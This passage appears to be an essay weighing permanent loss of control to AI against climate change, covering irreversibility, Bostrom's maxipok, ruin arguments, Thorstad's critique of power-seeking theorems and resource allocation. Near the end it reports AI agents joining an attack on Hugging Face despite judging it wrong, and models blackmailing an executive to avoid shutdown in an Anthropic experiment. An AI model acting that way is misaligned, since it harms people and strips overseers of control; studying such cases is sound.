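A person could reach the same answer by multiplication, but only by treating the loss of control as at least as bad as a billion trillion deaths. Some estimates of how many people could live in the far future exceed that number. But the difference between the two risks would then be a very large difference of degree, and the person would have to change their mind if the estimate fell far enough.

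If preventing a permanent loss of control to AI had absolute priority, famines and floods would matter only when two policies affected the chance of that loss equally. Almost everything a government does might slightly change that chance, so in practice famines and floods would never matter.

People refuse some trades at any price, which lends some support to putting permanent losses in a different category. Most would not sell themselves into slavery for any sum. But refusing to accept a certain loss at any price doesn't commit anyone to avoiding every tiny chance of it. The same people drive to work, although they might die on the way, because the risk is small.

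Giving permanent losses absolute priority also requires a sharp line between them and very long ones. A loss of control lasting a million years is worse than one lasting a thousand, but few people would call it infinitely worse. Losses would therefore have to become infinitely worse somewhere between extremely long and endless, and nobody could tell those two apart beforehand from the available evidence. William MacAskill sees no sharp line between lock-in and other lasting effects, which fits his account of regimes that secure themselves in stages.

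Another difficulty, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), is that every loss is literally irreversible because time runs only one way. He thinks people who worry about irreversibility usually mean something narrower. They may want to keep their options open, which economists measure as quasi-option value, or they may fear losing something that has no substitute, such as a species.

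A death in a heatwave is as permanent as any other loss. If permanence alone gave a loss absolute priority, every preventable death would have absolute priority, including those caused by warming. Someone who puts AI risk in a different category can reasonably reply that only losses permanent for humanity as a whole should count, but then the number of people affected matters as much as permanence.

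### Bostrom's rule and its critics

In 2002, Nick Bostrom classified disasters by scale, as personal, local or global, and by whether they were endurable or terminal. He reserved "existential" for disasters that were both global and terminal. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, quotes his example of a local terminal risk, a genocide that wipes out a people. So Bostrom accepts that a loss can be final for its victims but not for humanity.

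He also proposed maximising the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this "maxipok", offered it as a rule of thumb, and said that people have other moral aims too.

*Endgame Philosophy* calls the classification callous. Bostrom had written that even the worst wars and plagues were, for humanity as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The chapter replies that people who commit genocide are trying to permanently change what human beings can be, which comes close to Bostrom's definition of an existential risk. It also cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through much of what others now fear from climate change, including collapsing ecosystems, forced relocation and the break-up of their cultures.

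This criticism shows how much the word "endurable" depends on who is speaking, since the people who died in those disasters did not endure them. It is not a reason to give preventing human extinction a low priority.

The philosophers MacAskill and Guive Assadi share Bostrom's concern for the distant future but object to his rule. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), they argue that it makes sense only if almost every future is either close to the best possible or close to worthless. If many futures lie in between, a rule based only on whether people avoided catastrophe leaves out most of what matters.

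For example, suppose one policy gives humanity a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and, if it succeeds, a future 10% as good as the best one. Another gives an 88% chance and a future 20% as good. Bostrom's rule favours the first policy because it is more likely to avoid catastrophe. On average, though, the second is worth almost twice as much (17.6% of the best future instead of 9%).

The rule also doesn't put AI in a different category from climate change. Toby Ord estimated that warming has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If he is right, halving that chance counts as much as cutting the chance of one from AI by 0.05 percentage points. Someone who follows the rule will care more about AI only if they think it is more likely to cause such a catastrophe or easier to make safe.

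### When an average gain hides certain ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and three colleagues gave a different reason for a special rule. They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when a risk could bring ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery, and when people face that risk repeatedly.

Imagine a gambler who stakes everything on each round of a game. Each round has a 95% chance of increasing the gambler's money by 20% and a 5% chance of wiping it out. On average, a round increases the money by 14%.

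| Rounds | Chance of still having any money | Average money, as a multiple of the starting amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 3.7 |
| 20 | 36% | 14 |
| 50 | 8% | 700 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 490,000 |

The average keeps growing because a few lucky gamblers become enormously rich, but almost all the others end up with nothing. Humanity has only one future to stake, so a high average across many imagined humanities would do it little good.

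This is a strong argument against repeatedly taking a risk that never gets smaller. It is weaker if people take the risk only a few times, or if each success makes the next attempt much safer. It also assumes that the gambler can avoid ruin by quitting. A world that refused to build advanced AI might later succumb to a pandemic that AI could have prevented. If every choice carries some chance of ruin, people can't decide just by following the rule "avoid ruin" and have to compare probabilities.

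The argument doesn't single out AI either. Taleb and his colleagues were writing mainly about genetically modified crops, which most biologists consider no more dangerous than ordinary ones. In 2015, four of the five made a similar argument for cutting carbon emissions, reasoning that because there is only one planet, doubts about climate models are a reason for more caution. Before using the rule, somebody has to judge which dangers could cause ruin, and the conclusion depends mostly on that judgement.

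### Would it be wrong for a kind AI to rule people?

If AI governed people well forever, the yearly shortfall in welfare might be zero or even negative, but many people would still object to losing control.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit gives the example of a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave can still do only what the master allows. Pettit calls this domination and counts it as a loss of freedom. People under a kind AI that they could not challenge or remove would be in the same position, however healthy and comfortable they were.

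Henry Campbell-Bannerman, soon to be Britain's prime minister, took a similar view in a 1905 speech, saying that "good government could never be a substitute for government by the people themselves". But anyone who defends self-government has to specify who it includes. Campbell-Bannerman's government went on to restore self-government to the Transvaal, a conquered Boer republic in southern Africa, and let only white men vote.

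One objection is that most people have little control to lose. A voter in a large democracy almost never decides an election, and billions of people live under governments they can't vote out. But citizens of a dictatorship can still hope that the army will split, that the dictator will die or that their grandchildren will see a free election. Permanent AI rule would take away those hopes.

Permanence matters here because people who cannot remove a ruler are dominated from the first day, even if the ruler never treats them badly. Adding up yearly losses leaves out that domination. Of the three meanings, this one best supports a difference in kind.

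Permanence doesn't give self-government absolute priority. If a kind AI could prevent most deaths from disease and old age, but only by ruling for ever, some people would refuse and others would accept, and neither answer seems absurd. Similarly, nothing can replace a lost species, to use Sunstein's example, yet governments still build roads through the habitats of rare animals.

Warming can also destroy self-government, as it would for a coral-island nation whose people had to live permanently under another country's laws. But AI might take self-government from everyone, leaving no free country to move to.

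### The argument in the newspapers

After a series of alarming statements about AI in September 2026, journalists began asking whether AI had become a greater threat than climate change. Chico Harlan of the New York Times put the question to people on both sides, in an article that Malaysia's The Star later reprinted as *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026). Ord told him that, among the things that could end humanity, AI was a greater danger than climate change.

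Leah Stokes, who studies environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had argued the opposite a week earlier. She complained that AI was taking up all of people's attention while climate change was already killing people. According to Harlan, her examples were that summer's heatwaves in Europe and an ice collapse in Nepal in August.

Ord and Stokes could both be right, because he was talking about which danger is more likely to end humanity and she about which one is hurting people now. They disagree only when somebody has to weigh a known number of deaths against an uncertain chance of a permanent loss.

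Stokes has much better evidence for her half of the comparison. Scientists can measure temperatures and count extra deaths in a heatwave, but nobody has observed an AI takeover. The climate case doesn't depend on enormous death tolls. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *I [don’t] see dead people*, warns campaigners against predicting "billions of deaths" and compares warming to the Great Depression. Americans suffered hunger, homelessness and mass unemployment between 1930 and 1933, yet death rates fell at almost every age, so a comparison that counted only deaths would have missed most of the harm.

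By December, Aronoff (2026) was arguing in *Climate Politics Must Reckon with a Climate That Is Already Deadly* that politics could no longer rest on avoiding a future crisis, citing recent floods in California.

However, the harm people can already see may not be the harm that most needs preventing. If a loss of control to AI were permanent, people could not wait to observe a case before acting. That is a reason to take theoretical arguments about AI seriously, but it does not make a weak argument stronger.

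Harlan also spoke to two researchers who made the contrast between the dangers look less sharp. One of them, Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, described a gradual AI disaster in which people would automate one process after another until the whole system ran itself, and then something would go wrong. He also said that people come to see gradual changes as normal. That could apply to such a disaster as easily as to warming.

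Katherine Richardson, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, said that nobody knows whether people could flourish in a world two or three degrees warmer, since they made most of their progress within a narrow range of temperatures. She warned that people might also lose control of warming, because its effects can cause more warming. Her warning is fair, since an ice sheet can keep melting without resisting people. But people who could not stop the melting could still decide where to live and how to govern themselves.

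### Which danger gets too much attention?

Earlier in the same month, The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) made the opposite complaint to Stokes's about attention. It described a Russian drone that had selected its own final target at a Ukrainian petrol station and killed three civilians. The news got a few paragraphs in a few places, while by the writer's admittedly unscientific count, the media ran 156 articles about hosepipe bans that weekend.

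James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, gave a reason why people might fear AI too much. He told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. For example, they worry more about flying than driving, although driving is more dangerous. This tendency may explain why a fear spreads, but it doesn't show whether the fear is justified, since people were right to fear some new things, including nuclear weapons.

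It's also unclear whether worrying about AI makes people worry less about the climate. According to an Ipsos survey summarised in *The Wrong Apocalypse*, concern about the climate was still high across 31 countries in 2026, but in every one of them fewer people than in 2021 believed that their own actions made a difference. AI might have contributed to that decline, but the comparison starts before ChatGPT existed, and several years of failed climate promises would explain it just as well.

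Political leaders have less attention to spare than the public. Harlan reported that Presidents Trump and Xi, whose countries emit the most greenhouse gases, were expected to discuss AI safety but probably not the climate when they met that September.

Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, finds that the people who warn about AI and those who warn about climate change hardly overlap and rarely talk to each other. Trump claimed otherwise when he dismissed both dangers, saying that the warnings about AI came from the same people who had recently said climate change would end the world. Schliesser suspects that the separation is why fear of warming has come to look like a centre-left cause and fear of AI like a libertarian-right one, though he doesn't think these associations are fixed yet.

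### Would AI seek power at all?

The permanence of a loss matters only in proportion to the loss's probability. In *Our house is on fire*, Bhattacharya and Bera call the popular estimates of a 10–25% chance of disaster from AI mathematically unscientific, but they accept that such odds deserve to be taken seriously. The philosopher David Thorstad has examined one of the main arguments behind such estimates, that AI systems would seek power whatever their goals were.

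Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power would help an AI system achieve most goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that the system would pursue power, let alone enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Those who argue that AI systems would disempower humanity need to show that the systems would care so little about everything else that they would accept humanity's ruin to gain power.

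The usual explanation is that developers will make mistakes when they train AI. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated agent for having few dry tomato plants in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that this system was very simple, whereas a modern language model understands what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the correct moral reasons. He also thinks the degree of error matters, since an AI system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but not dangerous.

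Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems tend to seek power. The best-known proof, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, works by counting. In a simplified version, an agent can settle permanently in any of six states, one of which is being switched off. If the agent's rewards are shuffled at random among these states, being switched off is best only one time in six, so most of the possible agents would avoid it.

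Thorstad answers by imagining Dreamland, a set of 95 harmless states that designers put in place of the single "off" state. In these states the agent only counts sheep, and it can't leave them. The best of the 100 states is now in Dreamland 95% of the time, so by the same counting, most agents would go there and stay harmless. If someone objects that a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then counting states was a poor guide to agents' behavior in the original argument too.

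Thorstad's deeper objection is that developers train an AI system, however imperfectly, to want some things and not others, rather than choosing its values by shuffling them. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), he also argues that many of these arguments assume an AI wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't.

AI models' recent behaviour counts against part of this reply. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was wrong but joined it anyway, so a model's moral understanding is weak evidence about what it will do. Chatonsky cites a 2025 experiment by Anthropic in which 16 models from several companies worked in a simulated office and faced being shut down or replaced. Most of them tried to blackmail the executive responsible.

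Both cases show that current systems will do some harm for an advantage, but neither shows an AI system trying to rule the world. The agents in July were mostly trying to do well on a test, and the office was imaginary. This evidence is still far from what Thorstad says the argument needs. Specialists interpret such evidence very differently. Oren Etzioni, founding head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from the feared disasters, while Paul Christiano put the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year.

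Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to prove their conclusion. His objections also apply only to permanent loss of control through power-seeking AI. They don't cover a small group's rule through obedient AI or gradual disempowerment, neither of which requires an AI system that seeks power.

Even so, doubts like these can easily cancel the effect of permanence. In the earlier comparison, permanence made the loss to AI about nine times as large as the climate loss at the lowest discount rate. If Thorstad persuades someone to lower the probability of the AI loss by a factor of ten, that more than offsets the difference. He similarly concludes that doubts about speculative threats may make work on problems such as poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

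### How should people divide their effort?

Someone who gives absolute priority to avoiding permanent losses should spend everything on whatever most reduces the chance of one. At present that would probably be work on AI. Climate work would deserve money only if it did more to prevent a permanent collapse, or if it helped people keep control of AI.

Someone who thinks AI risk and climate risk differ only in degree would usually divide the money between them. Suppose AI risk matters three times as much as climate risk, and each doubling of spending on either problem does as much good as the doubling before. The best split is then three-quarters for AI and one-quarter for the climate, because the first few billion spent on either problem do much more good than the last few.

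That calculation assumes nobody has spent anything yet. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important dangers from AI, far fewer than work on climate change. If a hundred times as many people work on climate change, then under the same assumption the next person would do more good in AI safety even if climate change mattered fifty times as much.

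The assumption may be wrong, though. People who join the climate effort can build solar farms that are known to work, while people who join AI safety may spend ten years on a method that turns out to be useless, and the field might not yet be able to use many more of them. Money for the two problems isn't fully interchangeable either, since governments and companies pay for most clean energy partly because they need the electricity.

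Another argument for putting AI first is that it may arrive first. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points*, a forum post, argues that AGI might be extremely dangerous or might make climate change far easier to solve, and that either would be a reason to deal with AI sooner. The post also acknowledges that if AGI came late, the world would have neglected warming in the meantime. Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t*, likewise thinks the real difference between the dangers is timing, not size, and wants more urgency about AI without less about the climate.

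Chatonsky would treat climate change as certain and urgent, and AI safety work as a bet on preventing the worst irreversible outcome. Pursuing both is sensible if a modest amount of money would greatly improve AI safety. The approach gives less guidance when the two efforts compete for the same funding.

People who care most about self-government would also spend the money differently within each field. In AI, they would pay for research on making AI obedient, but also for limits on automated armies and ways to keep courts and elections under human control, because a dictator would want obedient AI too. In climate, they would help threatened island nations keep their statehood and stay together as peoples.

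### Work that helps with both

Both problems require countries to restrain themselves when their rivals might not. Kristian Rönn, who worked on climate before turning to AI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he never considered climate the most important cause in itself. He thought global coordination was the most important, and that governments had made the most progress with it on climate. Methods of checking another country's emissions won't detect a secret AI project, but negotiators could reuse much of what they have learned about treaties, shared scientific reports and bringing rivals into talks.

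Chatonsky wants an AI version of the IPCC, with reports perhaps every six months because the technology changes so fast. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, though it is far younger and smaller than the IPCC. Harlan credits the yearly climate conferences with helping to lower projected warming from about 4°C to 2.6°C, but they have been running for three decades, and there may be less time to address the risks from AI.

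AI can help directly with climate damage. Harlan mentions better disaster warnings and projects that use AI to protect the coasts of the Maldives. But for now AI also makes emissions harder to cut. AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. A United Nations University institute expects that by 2030 they will use three times as much electricity as Nigeria, Pakistan and Bangladesh combined, which together have about 650 million people. Murat Kurum, the Turkish minister chairing the November 2026 climate conference, put AI's energy use on its agenda.

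Limits on new data centres could therefore reduce emissions and give safety researchers more time. They would also delay any benefits AI might have for the climate. If only one country adopted limits, companies might build elsewhere, perhaps where the electricity comes from coal. The major countries could avoid most of that problem by agreeing on limits, but they would need a way to inspect one another's data centres, as they would under any agreement to slow dangerous AI.
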